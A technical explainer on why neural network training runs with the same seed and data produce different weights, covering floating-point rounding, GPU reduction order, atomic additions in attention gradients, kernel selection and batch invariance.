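# Why neural network training runs with the same seed and data still produce different models

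## What makes two training runs identical, and how rounding breaks it

Training a neural network means adjusting its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, in many small steps to reduce its errors on example data. Parts of the procedure are random, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. Programmers control this randomness with a seed, a number from which the computer generates the sequence of random draws. Two runs with the same code, seed and data still often produce models with different weights, and sometimes the models' answers differ too. This happens because computers round the result of nearly every addition, and two runs may add the same numbers in a different order, which can change the total.

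Two results are *bitwise identical* when they agree in every bit of every stored number. Agreement to six decimal places does not count.

### One training step

A training run repeats one step many thousands of times. Each step starts with a batch, a group of examples from the data. For a language model, the examples are stretches of text divided into tokens (words or pieces of words). In the forward pass, the computer runs the batch through the network's layers, mostly by multiplying matrices, to produce predictions. The loss is a single number that measures the errors in those predictions, usually as an average over the tokens in the batch. The backward pass goes through the layers in reverse and uses the chain rule to calculate a slope for each weight, which is how fast the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. These slopes form the gradient. The optimizer then uses the gradient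 to change the weights. The simplest optimizer subtracts from each weight its slope times a small constant, the learning rate. AdamW, a common choice for language models, also keeps running averages of past gradients and of their squares, and carries this optimizer state from step to step along with the weights.

In symbols, with $\theta_t$ for the weights before step $t$ and $s_t$ for the optimizer state:

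$$(\theta_{t+1},\, s_{t+1}) = F_A(\theta_t,\, s_t,\, B_t,\, r_t)$$

Here $B_t$ is the batch and $r_t$ stands for the random draws within the step, such as those of dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training. The subscript $A$ stands for the arithmetic, meaning which operations the machine performs, in which number format and in which order. We need $A$ because the result on a computer depends on these choices, whereas in exact arithmetic every correct way of evaluating $F$ gives the same answer.

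Two runs that start from bitwise identical weights and optimizer state, and that agree in $B$, $r$ and $A$ at every step, stay identical to the end. If a single bit of a single weight differs after step 100, step 101 starts from different numbers, and the runs are no longer guaranteed to agree. *Open-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026), a report on a language model whose training outsiders can replay, treats training as one chain from initialization to convergence, in which one operation that fails to reproduce makes the whole trajectory uncheckable. *CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for bitwise identical training in a 4-bit number format, adds three things that must match: the masks (which exclude some tokens from the calculation), the number that divides the summed loss, and the points at which the program rounds a result to a narrower format.

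A seed controls $r_t$. It usually also fixes the starting weights and the shuffling of the data, because software derives both from random draws. It does not affect $A$, and even its control over the random draws is limited. PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2026), a documentation page for a widely used training framework, notes that Python and the numerical library NumPy have their own random number generators, which need separate seeds. The page guarantees the same series of random numbers only in the same environment. It does not guarantee completely reproducible results across releases or platforms, or between a CPU and a GPU, even when the seeds match. According to Donaghy and colleagues, a CPU, an NVIDIA GPU and an Apple GPU generate three different sequences from one seed.

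### Rounding, and why the grouping of a sum matters

Computers store most non-integer numbers in floating point, a binary version of scientific notation:

$$\pm\, m \times 2^{e}, \qquad 1 \le m < 2$$

The number $m$ is the significand and $e$ the exponent. For example, −192 is −1.5 × 2⁷. A format reserves a fixed number of bits, $p$, for the significand, so it contains as many numbers between 1 and 2 as between 2 and 4 or between 256 and 512. The gap between neighbouring numbers therefore doubles at every power of two.

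The two formats that matter most here are FP32, which occupies 32 bits and has $p = 24$, and BF16 (bfloat16), which occupies 16 bits and has $p = 8$. BF16 came from Google and is now common in training. Higham (2020) explains in *What is bfloat16 arithmetic* that BF16 has as many exponent bits as FP32 and so covers nearly the same range, but it holds only about three decimal digits where FP32 holds about eight. Large BF16 values are widely spaced. For example, 65,280, 65,536 and 66,048 are consecutive.

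When the exact result of an addition falls between two representable numbers, the machine rounds it to the nearer one. In a tie it normally takes the neighbour whose last significand bit is 0. If $\mathrm{fl}(a+b)$ denotes the computed sum, then

$$\mathrm{fl}(a+b) = (a+b)(1+\delta), \qquad |\delta| \le u$$

where $u = 2^{-p}$ is the *unit roundoff*, the largest relative error of one correctly rounded operation. For BF16 it is 1/256, or about 0.4%. For FP32 it is about 0.00000006. The error $\delta$ depends on where the exact sum happens to lie between its neighbours, so it changes with the numbers that go into the addition. That dependence is what makes the grouping of a longer sum matter.

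Take 256 + 1 + 1 in BF16. Between 256 and 512 the representable numbers lie 2 apart, so BF16 has 256 and 258 but no 257. Adding from the left, 256 + 1 gives 257 exactly, a tie, and the tie rule returns 256. Adding the second 1 repeats the same calculation with the same outcome. If the machine adds the two ones first, it gets 2, and 256 + 2 = 258 needs no rounding:

$$(256 + 1) + 1 = 256, \qquad 256 + (1 + 1) = 258$$

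Adding a thousand more ones from left to right would still leave the total at 256. The same thing happens in FP32 at larger values. Just above $2^{24}$ = 16,777,216, FP32 numbers are 2 apart, so $(2^{24}+1)+1$ gives 16,777,216 while $2^{24}+(1+1)$ gives 16,777,218. Floating-point addition is commutative, so $a+b$ and $b+a$ agree to the last bit, but it is not associative.

The effect also occurs with numbers closer in size. An NVIDIA white paper on floating point adds three FP32 values that lie just above 2, 1 and 8. Two ways of grouping them give totals near 11 that differ in the last bit, by about one millionth. Each addition follows IEEE 754, the standard for floating-point arithmetic, so any compliant processor gets the same two totals. Rounding gives the same result for the same two numbers every time, so a discrepancy appears only when the program groups the numbers differently.

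Because of rounding, a computer can get different totals when it adds the same numbers in different orders. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a Thinking Machines Lab essay on why language models give varying answers to the same question, adds eight numbers whose true sum is zero (1, 0.01, 0.00001, 0.0000000001 and their negatives) in 10,000 random orders and gets 102 different totals, all tiny. *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications* (Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues, 2024) shuffles lists of random numbers in FP64, a format with about sixteen decimal digits. The total changed by about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ for a list of 100 numbers and by up to 4 × 10⁻¹³ for lists of a million. Changes this small would rarely matter on their own, but training feeds the result of each step into the next.

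### Why a GPU splits its sums

A *reduction* is an operation that combines many numbers into one, usually by adding them. Its *reduction order* is the order and grouping in which it adds them. A training step consists largely of reductions. Each entry of a matrix product is a sum of hundreds or thousands of products, layers that rescale their inputs use sums to do so, the loss is an average, and the gradient of a weight is a sum of contributions from every token in the batch.

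GPUs, the processors that do this work, are fast because they perform many simple calculations at once. A *kernel* is a program that carries out one operation on a GPU, such as a matrix multiplication. Launching a kernel starts many threads, often millions, which all run the same code on different pieces of the data. NVIDIA's *Programming Model*, part of its guide for programmers, explains that the threads are grouped into *thread blocks* and that each block runs on one *streaming multiprocessor* (SM), one of the tens or hundreds of computing units on the chip. The blocks may run in any order, in parallel or one after another, and a block generally cannot rely on the results of another block in the same launch.

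If a kernel adds 4,096 numbers from left to right on one thread, it performs 4,095 additions, each waiting for the one before, while the rest of the chip is idle. If many threads add the numbers in pairs, then add the pair sums in pairs, and so on, they perform the same 4,095 additions in only 12 rounds. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (Yang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) represents each reduction as a tree of additions. For $n$ numbers, the longest chain of dependent additions ranges from $n-1$ in the left-to-right sum to $\log_2 n$, rounded up, in a balanced tree, so fast kernels split the sum to shorten the chain.

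A GPU builds the tree in stages. Each thread first adds its own numbers. The threads of a *warp*, a group of 32 on NVIDIA hardware, then combine their partial sums, and the warps of a block combine theirs through the block's shared memory. If the sum spans several blocks, another stage combines their results. Changing the number of threads per block, or the number of values each thread holds, changes which numbers are added together first, and so moves the parentheses in the written-out sum.

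Four BF16 numbers are enough to see the consequence. If a kernel had to add 256, 1, 1 and 1 and kept its partial sums in BF16, three ways of organizing the work would give three answers:

| Grouping | Result |
|---|---|
| ((256 + 1) + 1) + 1, one thread from the left | 256 |
| (256 + 1) + (1 + 1), two threads with a pair each | 258 |
| 256 + ((1 + 1) + 1), the large number last | 260 |

The exact sum is 259, which BF16 cannot represent, so the correctly rounded answer is 260. Matrix multiplication kernels usually keep their partial sums in FP32 even when the inputs are BF16. This makes the discrepancies far smaller, but they arise in the same way.

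A GPU can still repeat a calculation exactly. Thinking Machines Lab multiplied the same two 2,048 × 2,048 BF16 matrices a thousand times on a GPU, and every product was bitwise equal to the first. The threads of such a kernel may well finish in a varying order, but the tree fixes in advance where each partial sum is added. The lab therefore disputes the popular explanation that results differ because parallel threads finish in a random order. Its test covers only one forward operation, though. A training step contains others, especially in the backward pass, whose fastest kernels use *atomic additions*, in which each worker adds its partial sum to a shared total as soon as that sum is ready. For those operations, the popular explanation is right. Everywhere else, two runs diverge because they executed a different kernel or divided the work differently.

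### Three levels of sameness

"Reproducible" can mean several things, and much confusion arises when a claim doesn't specify which. It helps to ask what can change between two runs while the results stay identical bit for bit.

*Run-to-run determinism* means that the same configuration, on the same hardware and software, gives bitwise identical results each time. A reduction meets this standard if it combines its values in the same order on every run, whatever that order is. CUB, an NVIDIA library of basic GPU routines, does this by default for sums. The threads, warps and blocks combine their values in a fixed tree, and a second kernel adds up the blocks' results.

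*Layout invariance* means that results stay bitwise identical when the work is split across devices differently. The *parallelism layout* of a training job is how it is divided across and within GPUs, insofar as that determines the reduction order. Layouts change, for example, when a machine fails or more GPUs become free. When a job moves from two GPUs to four, each GPU adds fewer terms of some sums, so the additions are grouped differently even if every kernel is perfectly repeatable. Rhyner and colleagues observed this with Qwen3-8B-Base, an openly available language model with eight billion parameters. In both number formats they tried (BF16 and the 4-bit MXFP4), a second run on two GPUs reproduced the first bit for bit, while an otherwise identical run on four GPUs gave different losses. Run-to-run determinism allows a different order for each layout, whereas layout invariance requires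 either one order for all layouts or sums without intermediate rounding.

*Hardware invariance* means that results stay bitwise identical on a different type or make of processor. Even a common reduction order does not guarantee this. Rhyner and colleagues point out that vendors round the intermediate results of low-precision matrix multiplication differently, so the same additions in the same order can still give different bits. A compiler may also turn $a \times b + c$ into one instruction that rounds once on one processor and into two instructions that each round on another. In practice the order tends to change too, since a different GPU has a different number of SMs and the software picks different kernels for it. *Deterministic mode*, a framework setting that allows only kernels with a repeatable result, does not prevent any of these differences. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling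 Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) notes that for two generations of NVIDIA GPU, the V100 and the H100, controls that force deterministic operations within one architecture do not remove the differences between architectures.

The type of processor matters here, but the individual card does not. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports identical outputs from separate cards of the same type, which would be expected if the chip's design fixes both the number of active SMs and the order in which its matrix circuits add.

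Each level places stricter requirements on the arithmetic than the one before, but hardware invariance does not guarantee layout invariance. A system can enforce the same order of operations on every make of processor and still produce different bits when the job moves to more GPUs. Rhyner and colleagues note that several systems for reproducing runs on other hardware have this limitation. The terminology also varies. Donaghy and colleagues reserve "determinism" for identical results on one machine and use "bitwise reproducibility" for identical results across hardware. A claim that a training run is reproducible is therefore of little use unless it specifies what was allowed to vary.

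### What identical runs are for

Most people who train a model don't need identical runs. Two models with slightly different weights may score equally well, and making runs exactly repeatable often slows training. Repeatability becomes valuable when someone has to work out what caused a difference between runs.

Engineers commonly need identical runs for debugging. If the loss spikes during a long run, an engineer wants to restart from an earlier checkpoint and reproduce the spike. If the repeat takes a slightly different path, the spike may not recur, and the engineer can't tell whether a programming error or rounding caused it. Rounding also complicates tests of new code. A new kernel and its reference version add in different orders, so testers accept results that agree within a tolerance. A tolerance wide enough for harmless rounding can also let a faulty kernel through. A tolerance can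 also be too narrow. Shanmugavelu and colleagues mention that some tests of CP2K, a quantum simulation program, have tolerances as low as 10⁻¹⁴, which is less than the shift they got by shuffling a long sum. *DASH* (2026), a paper on faster deterministic kernels for language models, describes bitwise repeatable training as an increasingly standard practice in industry, and cites diagnosing instabilities and evaluating architectural changes as reasons.

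An auditor can check that a published model came from the published data and code by rerunning parts of the training and comparing the weights. If honest reruns differ slightly, the auditor has to accept slight differences. Donaghy and colleagues argue that this leaves room for tampering, because a few data points can be enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. With bitwise comparison, any deviation counts as a failure. But run-to-run determinism is of little use to an auditor, who seldom owns the developer's cluster. The check has to work on another kind of processor, and usually on far fewer processors.

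The remaining use is in experiments that change one thing, such as adding a set of documents to the training data, training again, and comparing the two models to see what the documents did. If two runs without any change already produce different models, this comparison mixes the effect of the documents with the effect of rounding. Run-to-run determinism is enough to separate the two effects, provided that the added documents do not alter the layout or the choice of kernels. Researchers have to check this, because longer or additional examples can change the shapes of the matrices and therefore the order of the sums.

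## Atomic additions and GPU kernels that sum in a varying order

Only a few kernels in a training step use atomic additions, but one of them computes the gradients of attention, the operation a language model uses to relate each token to the others. Attention usually runs in every layer at every step, so at least one of these sums usually differs between two runs early in training.

### How an atomic addition works

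To add a number to a total in memory, a thread reads the total, adds its number and writes the result back. If two threads do this at once, both may read the old total, and whichever writes last overwrites the other's result. An atomic addition makes the three steps indivisible, so one thread has to finish before the next can begin. NVIDIA's function for this, `atomicAdd`, ensures that every number is added exactly once, but it does not fix the order of the additions.

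Suppose a kernel adds up a million numbers this way:

1. It sets a total in the GPU's memory to zero and gives each thread block a share of the numbers.
2. Each block adds its share in a fixed tree, so its partial sum has the same bits on every run.
3. As soon as a block is done, one of its threads atomically adds the partial sum to the total.
4. The total is complete when the last block has added its part.

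Only step 3 varies. Suppose three blocks, A, B and C, compute the FP32 partial sums 1, $2^{-24}$ and $2^{-24}$. FP32 numbers just above 1 are $2^{-23}$ apart, so $1 + 2^{-24}$ falls halfway between two of them and rounds down to 1. If A's sum is added first or second, rounding discards both small numbers and the total is 1. If A's sum is added last, B's and C's have already combined into $2^{-23}$, which is large enough to raise the total to about 1.00000012. Four of the six orders give the lower total and two give the higher one.

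When a total starts at zero, the order of additions can change it only if there are at least three contributions. Two contributions give the same sum in either order because floating-point addition is commutative.

The arrival order varies because of small changes in delays, such as how long a block waits for a free SM or for data from memory. Shanmugavelu and colleagues note that the details of NVIDIA's scheduler are proprietary, which makes the resulting noise hard to model. They ran the kind of sum described above 10,000 times on each of 100 lists of a million FP64 numbers and compared every total with one from a fixed order. The relative differences were roughly normally distributed, with a mean and spread that depended on the data and the type of GPU. When every thread instead added its number atomically, without any trees, the distribution was no longer normal, and the researchers could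 not explain its shape. So it isn't safe to assume that this noise is always normally distributed.

A kernel that computes a single total can avoid the problem with little extra time. Each block writes its partial sum to its own slot in memory, then raises a shared counter by one. The block that brings the counter to its final value adds up all the slots in a fixed order, so the additions are the same whichever block finishes last. In Shanmugavelu and colleagues' timings, on lists of about four million numbers, this kind of kernel took 0.2% longer than the atomic version on an NVIDIA V100 and 7.8% longer on the newer GH200. They see no reason to use atomic additions for a plain sum. Training kernels use them where separate slots are hard to manage, either because the program learns only at run time which numbers belong to which total, or because there are so many totals that a copy for every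 block would fill the memory.

The order of atomic additions affects the total only when the additions involve rounding. Integer addition is exact as long as the total stays within range, so integers give the same total in any order. *FoldAttention* (Achanta, 2026) uses this fact in an attention kernel. Each block rounds its contributions to multiples of the same small number, chosen before the sum begins. The blocks then add these multiples as integers, in whatever order they finish.

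### Sums whose destinations depend on the data

In *Reproducibility of CUDAExtension*, a thread on PyTorch's user forum, Thomas describes what programs usually compute with `atomicAdd` as an "index add", which as an ordinary loop is `foo[key[i]] += value[i]`. Each value has a key that identifies the total it belongs to. A CPU would add the values one after another, but on a GPU thousands of threads handle different values at once, so values with the same key are added to their total in an unpredictable order. A programmer can't assign each total to one block in advance because the keys are part of the data. Thomas suggests sorting the values by key so that each thread can add up one stretch of the list. He also suggests adding in FP64 and rounding the total back to FP32, which would hide most of the variation but might not remove all of it.

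A language model starts by looking up each token in the embedding, a table with one row of weights for every token in the vocabulary. The lookup only copies rows, so its result can't vary. The backward pass computes the embedding's gradient by index addition, summing for each row the gradients from every position where its token occurred. A common word may occur thousands of times in a batch.

Whether that sum repeats depends on the kernel. In *Embedding became non-deterministic in PyTorch 2.11*, another thread on the forum, a user reports that some models stopped giving repeatable results after an upgrade from version 2.8 to 2.12. The user traced the change to a new kernel for embedding gradients, apparently added in version 2.11, that PyTorch uses for some shapes. Someone from PyTorch replied that individual operations may gain or lose repeatability by default, and that only deterministic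 mode guarantees it.

The same asymmetry between the two passes appears in many other operations. When the forward pass copies a number to several places, the backward pass adds up the gradients from all of them, by the chain rule. This happens when selecting rows of a matrix, repeating elements, or padding an image by copying its edge. Convolutions, the basic layers of many image models, slide a small grid of weights across an image. Each pixel falls under several positions of the grid, so its gradient is a sum over those positions, and the gradient of each weight is a sum over all positions in all images. PyTorch warns that some convolution algorithms in cuDNN, NVIDIA's library of neural network kernels, can give different results from run to run unless the user requests deterministic algorithms.

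The order of arrival can also affect a sum indirectly. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks, which may sit on different GPUs. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a report on a large language model of this type, describes a backward pass in which SMs from several GPUs write to one buffer and coordinate which positions they write to. If the rows land in a different order, a later kernel that always adds them from top to bottom gets a different sum. The developers prevented this by fixing the order of the tokens beforehand and giving each sending GPU its own part of the buffer.

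Shanmugavelu and colleagues measured how much such kernels vary. They compared two output arrays $A$ and $B$, each with $D$ elements, using the mean relative difference and the share of elements that differ:

$$V_{\mathrm{ermv}} = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D} \frac{|A_i - B_i|}{|A_i|}, \qquad V_c = \frac{1}{D}\,\#\{\,i : A_i \neq B_i\,\}$$

Both are zero only if the arrays are bitwise identical. The team tested the operations that PyTorch's documentation then called nondeterministic, using 10,000 runs on an H100 GPU, and only a handful varied. The largest mean relative differences were $5.0 \times 10^{-6}$ for `index_add`, $4.5 \times 10^{-6}$ for a two-dimensional transposed convolution (the operation that also computes a convolution's input gradient) and $3.4 \times 10^{-6}$ for `scatter_reduce`, which is closely related to `index_add`. If the arrays were in FP32, PyTorch's default format,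 the figure for `index_add` is more than 80 times the unit roundoff. A likely reason is cancellation. When large positive and negative terms sum to nearly zero, $V_{\mathrm{ermv}}$ divides a small absolute error by that near-zero total, which gives a large relative error.

Size had the largest effect on whether results varied. Some operations gave identical results across runs in some settings, but larger inputs made variation more likely. When `scatter_reduce` worked on 2,000 elements, between 0.5% and 1% of its outputs differed for most output sizes, but about 10% differed when the output was as long as the input.

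The team also trained a small graph neural network 1,000 times, with ten passes through the data each time, to classify scientific papers by their text and citations. The only operation that varied between runs was `index_add`. All 1,000 models ended with different weights, though their losses were similar. This 2024 experiment used a network with just two graph layers, so it is weak evidence of how much two large language models would differ.

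### The backward pass of attention

In attention, each token $i$ has a query vector $q_i$, a key vector $k_i$ and a value vector $v_i$. The kernel multiplies query $i$ with key $j$ to get a score, then turns each query's scores into weights $P_{ij}$ that add up to 1. The output for token $i$ is the weighted sum of the values, $o_i = \sum_j P_{ij} v_j$.

The backward pass starts from $dO_i$, the gradient of the loss with respect to $o_i$, and works out $dS_{ij}$, the gradient with respect to each score. Apart from a constant factor, the gradients of the three vectors are then

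$$dV_j = \sum_i P_{ij}\, dO_i, \qquad dK_j = \sum_i dS_{ij}\, q_i, \qquad dQ_i = \sum_j dS_{ij}\, k_j$$

The gradient sums in attention can be pictured on a grid with a row for each query and a column for each key. The sums for $dV$ and $dK$ run down the columns, and the sums for $dQ$ run along the rows. FlashAttention, a widely used family of attention kernels, cuts this grid into tiles. *DASH* explains that FlashAttention divides the keys among the SMs, so each SM works through the tiles in a strip of neighbouring columns one after another. The SM keeps the running sums for $dK$ and $dV$ in its registers, the fastest storage on the chip. No other SM has tiles from those columns, so the order of these additions never changes.

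Each tile also yields a contribution to $dQ$ for its rows, and each row crosses every strip. The contributions to one row of $dQ$ therefore come from many SMs, which by default add them atomically in the GPU's main memory. With a sequence of 16,384 tokens and strips 128 keys wide, there are 128 strips, so each element of $dQ$ may receive 128 contributions in any order.

Most language models use a causal mask, which stops a token from attending to later ones. A query early in the text then receives contributions from only a few strips. In the same example, the first 256 tokens get at most two each. If the kernel adds one contribution per strip to a total that starts at zero, the $dQ$ for these tokens should repeat exactly, and the variation should start with the tokens after them.

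Giving each SM a strip of rows would make $dQ$ repeatable, but $dK$ and $dV$ would then collect contributions from many SMs. Some kernels compute $dQ$ in a separate pass, which means reading the keys and values twice. Others store every contribution and add them up later, which takes more memory. Atomic additions avoid the second read and the extra memory, but they aren't always faster. In *TurboPairFormer* (2026), which concerns a protein-folding model, a fixed-order sum for $dQ$ was faster than both atomic versions at one of the vector sizes tested.

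The division between $dQ$ and the other two gradients does not hold for every model. Many recent models use grouped-query attention, in which several queries share one key and value. Achanta points out that $dK$ and $dV$ then receive contributions from all the queries in the group, which may be on different SMs. Sparse attention, in which each query looks at only some of the keys, can reverse the pattern. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, conventional kernels for sparse attention accumulate the gradients of the keys and values atomically. DeepSeek instead gives each SM its own buffer, then sums the buffers in a fixed order.

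*DASH* ran ten identical backward passes and, for each, recorded the largest difference between any gradient element and its reference value. These differences averaged $2.4 \times 10^{-4}$ without a mask and $4.9 \times 10^{-4}$ with a causal mask. The average was 0 in deterministic mode, where the SMs add their contributions in a fixed order.

Achanta measured how often kernels that sum in a varying order still return identical bits. For a range of input shapes, he called each kernel three times on the same input and counted the shapes for which all three results matched. For five of the shapes, he also measured the largest difference over ten runs.

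| Attention backward kernel | Shapes with identical bits in three calls | Largest difference in ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| FlashAttention-3 | 1 of 73 | 3.9 × 10⁻³ |
| FlashAttention-4 | 3 of 141 | 2.0 × 10⁻³ |
| cuDNN | 11 of 136 | 4.9 × 10⁻⁴ |
| FlashAttention-3, deterministic mode | 73 of 73 | 0 |
| FlashAttention-4, deterministic mode | 141 of 141 | 0 |

Even the 8% for cuDNN may be too high, because three matching calls don't rule out a mismatch on the fourth. A model with dozens of layers calls such a kernel dozens of times per step, so two training runs should diverge within the first few steps, probably in the first.

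These differences are much larger than rounding errors in FP32, the format in which the kernels add the contributions. To the precision given, every non-zero maximum in the two papers is a power of two, from $2^{-12}$ (2.4 × 10⁻⁴) to $2^{-8}$ (3.9 × 10⁻³). This would happen if the FP32 totals changed only slightly, and the final rounding to BF16 then left most elements unchanged but moved some to the neighbouring BF16 number. Between 1/32 and 1/16, for example, BF16 numbers are $2^{-12}$ apart, so an element there that rounds to the neighbouring number changes by 0.4% to 0.8%.

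Summing in a fixed order doesn't make the gradient more accurate. Achanta also compared each kernel with an FP32 reference calculation, and FlashAttention-3's worst relative error was about 0.25% with or without deterministic mode.

### Matrix multiplication and the operations that repeat

Matrix multiplication accounts for most of the arithmetic in a training step, and it usually gives identical results when run again on the same inputs. Multiplying an $M \times K$ matrix by a $K \times N$ matrix gives $M \times N$ outputs, each a sum of $K$ products. A kernel normally cuts the output into tiles and assigns each tile to one thread block, which adds all $K$ products for each output in a fixed order. With tiles of 128 × 128, an output of 4,096 × 4,096 has 1,024 tiles, enough to keep every SM on a large GPU busy.

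When an output is small, it has too few tiles and most of the chip would be idle, so kernels divide the individual sums as well. In *split-K*, several blocks each take a section of the $K$ products for the same tile. In *stream-K*, each SM gets an equal share of the total work, so the sum for one tile may begin on one SM and end on another. In both methods, several blocks hold partial sums for the same outputs, and the result varies if they add them in the order in which they finish. Kernels can avoid this variation. DeepSeek's model contains a multiplication whose output is only 24 numbers wide, and the developers had to use split-K for very small batches. *DeepSeek-V4* explains that each block writes out its partial sums separately and a later kernel adds them in a fixed order, which kept the result repeatable without slowing the calculation.

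*DASH* argues that training on large batches rarely needs split-K or stream-K, because the outputs are big enough to occupy the GPU, and that turning them off slows training only slightly. This is consistent with Thinking Machines Lab's test, in which a thousand runs of the same matrix multiplication gave identical results. However, that test used only one large square shape, and a training step may also include narrow ones.

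Elementwise operations, such as adding a bias or applying an activation function, calculate each output from its own inputs without a long sum, so there is no order to vary. Normalization layers do sum, but typically over the few thousand numbers that describe one token, which fit within one thread block. In the forward pass of attention, one block usually processes all the keys for a group of queries, so the sum for each query also stays within a block. PyTorch lists the forward pass of all four of its attention implementations as deterministic, but the backward pass of three of them varies by default.

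Some forward-pass operations also give varying results. A graph neural network uses index additions to gather information from neighbouring nodes, so its predictions can vary even when its weights do not. When Shanmugavelu and colleagues trained their network with a deterministic kernel and then ran it with the atomic one, about 12% of the output values differed, with a mean relative difference of 2.6 parts per million. In their tests, `cumsum`, which computes a running total, also varied, by up to 0.5 parts per million.

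### Operations that still lack a deterministic version

In deterministic mode, PyTorch uses a repeatable kernel where it has one and otherwise stops with an error. The documentation page *torch.use_deterministic_algorithms* lists the operations in both groups. For version 2.13, 22 entries lead to an error, 13 of them only when the program computes gradients, as one would expect if copying in the forward pass becomes adding in the backward pass. These 13 include several kinds of pooling (which shrinks an image by averaging or taking the maximum over small regions), padding by reflection, resizing by interpolation, and the CTC loss common in speech recognition. The other nine include histograms, weighted counts and the cumulative sum. Most of these operations matter more to image, video and speech models than to language models.

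Some operations overwrite values instead of adding them. If a program writes several values to the same location, only the last to arrive remains, so the results of two runs can differ completely, not just in the last bits.

PyTorch's deterministic mode now raises errors for fewer operations. In 2024, Shanmugavelu and colleagues got an error when they asked for a deterministic `scatter_reduce`. PyTorch now supports this for sums and means, and only products still fail. PyTorch's development documentation no longer lists the cumulative sum among the operations that raise errors. According to its release announcement, PyTorch 2.13 added a deterministic backward pass on NVIDIA GPUs to FlexAttention, a tool for writing custom forms of attention. NVIDIA's cuDNN library has had a deterministic backward pass for its attention kernel in one 16-bit format since version 9.18, but PyTorch does not use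 it yet and disables that kernel in deterministic mode.

The documentation can also be incomplete. The embedding gradient that began to vary was on neither list when the user reported it, and Shanmugavelu and colleagues had already warned in 2024 that the lists might contain errors or gaps. A direct check is to run the same backward pass many times on one batch, using the shapes from the real training run, and compare the gradients bit by bit.

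## Changes of kernel, software and hardware between runs

Two runs can diverge even if every kernel passes such a check, because the second run may use different kernels from the first. A GPU can carry out one matrix multiplication in thousands of ways, many of which add the products in different orders. The choice of kernel may depend on timing measurements, the shapes of the matrices, the installed software and the type of GPU.

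### Kernels chosen by a speed test

An autotuner times several kernels for an operation and keeps the fastest. PyTorch offers this for convolutions through cuDNN's benchmark mode. When a convolution with new dimensions comes up, cuDNN times several algorithms and uses the fastest one for those dimensions until the process ends. According to PyTorch's documentation, noise in the timings may lead to a different choice in the next run, even on the same machine. Repeating the operation within one process won't reveal this problem.

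Triton, a language and compiler for GPU kernels, also has an autotuner. The programmer leaves some parameters open, such as the tile size, and the autotuner compiles and times every listed combination. PyTorch's compiler generates Triton kernels that use this autotuner. Yang and colleagues point out that all the combinations compute the same mathematical function but may produce different bits, and that an ordinary autotuner can't determine which ones produce identical bits.

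Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, tested whether their autotuner makes the same choice each time it runs. For each of nine matrix shapes, it chose among 72 combinations of 18 tile configurations and four ways of splitting each sum (into 1, 2, 4 or 8 parts). They ran the search three times on one NVIDIA A100, and the choice changed for one shape because two candidates were almost equally fast. In a language model, one such change would affect every layer that uses the shape.

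Selecting a different candidate doesn't always change the bits of the result. For the small-batch shapes, the 72 candidates gave only four distinct results, because in these kernels the number of parts determined the order of the additions. The other parameters mostly changed the schedule. For example, a kernel can load data further ahead and still add the numbers in the same order. But Cooper and colleagues observed this in one version of Triton, and no specification guarantees it. Autotuning can also change the precision. In their tests, an autotuner that was free to choose the arithmetic selected TF32, a faster format with about three decimal digits of precision, in 26 of 27 cases.

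### Kernels chosen by a rule

Vendor libraries often choose by a fixed rule instead. cuBLAS, NVIDIA's closed-source library for matrix multiplication, uses an undisclosed cost model that takes the matrix dimensions as input. The same shape should get the same kernel on every run if the hardware and library version don't change. *Mojo* (2026), a paper on a programming language for financial AI, says such rules may also consider the current state of the device. If they do, two consecutive runs of the same model could use different kernels.

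cuBLAS can switch implementations between runs when a program uses several streams, which are queues of work that a GPU can process at the same time. The library stores intermediate results in scratch memory called a workspace. When several streams call cuBLAS at once, the workspace available to one call can depend on what the other streams are doing, so the library may choose an implementation that adds numbers in a different order. NVIDIA therefore guarantees bit-identical results only if a single stream is active or the program gives each stream its own workspace.

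The number format can also affect which kernel is chosen. In *Deterministic training when using mixed-precision*, a PyTorch forum thread about a 2021 build, a user reported that training a small image classifier became repeatable after they switched to mixed precision, which does part of the work in 16 bits. The user had not turned on any determinism setting. A reply suggested that cuDNN had chosen different kernels that happened to be repeatable, but nobody in the thread confirmed this.

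A software upgrade can change the rule for choosing a kernel, the kernels themselves, or both. According to *Mojo*, a new version of cuDNN may silently change the default kernel for a given shape. PyTorch does not guarantee reproducible results even between individual commits, the small changes that developers make between releases. Yang and colleagues warn that a GPU driver update can also change the results of an unchanged program, because some programs ship their kernels in an intermediate language that the driver translates into machine code when the program loads. To repeat a run months later, an engineer has to restore the libraries and the driver as well as the training code.

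Software can also change the input without anyone noticing. The prompt template for Llama 3.2, one of Meta's openly available language models, inserts the current date. When Cooper and colleagues ran tests past midnight, nominally identical configurations received different text. This alone raised the measured disagreement between GPUs from zero to as much as 37.6%. Training runs that use text from such a template could differ for the same reason.

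### Batch invariance

A kernel is *batch invariant* if its result for one row of a batch does not depend on how many other rows are in the batch. Mathematically, each row of a matrix product depends only on the matching row of the first matrix and on the whole second matrix. In its 2025 analysis, Thinking Machines Lab multiplied a row by a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, first alone and then as part of a batch of 2,048 rows. The two results differed by up to 1,669. This difference is large because the example adds products as large as a million, most of which cancel, but it is less than a millionth of the sum of the products' absolute values. Each calculation gave the same bits every time it was repeated, so the kernels were repeatable but not batch invariant.

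Batch size can affect the order of additions. A small batch produces few output tiles, so the kernel may use split-K. The kernel may also use *tensor cores* differently. These circuits multiply whole tiles in one instruction. An instruction for large tiles would waste most of its work on a small batch, so the library switches to one for smaller tiles, which may add in a different order. For a single row, the fastest kernels usually don't use tensor cores. In a stream-K kernel, a row's position in the batch can also affect the order, because the kernel splits the sums for different tiles at different points.

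Cooper and colleagues computed the same row of a matrix product at twelve batch sizes from 1 to 64, for six matrix shapes on three types of GPU. With cuBLAS, for every shape and GPU, the row matched its batch-size-1 result at only one of the twelve sizes, presumably batch size 1 itself.

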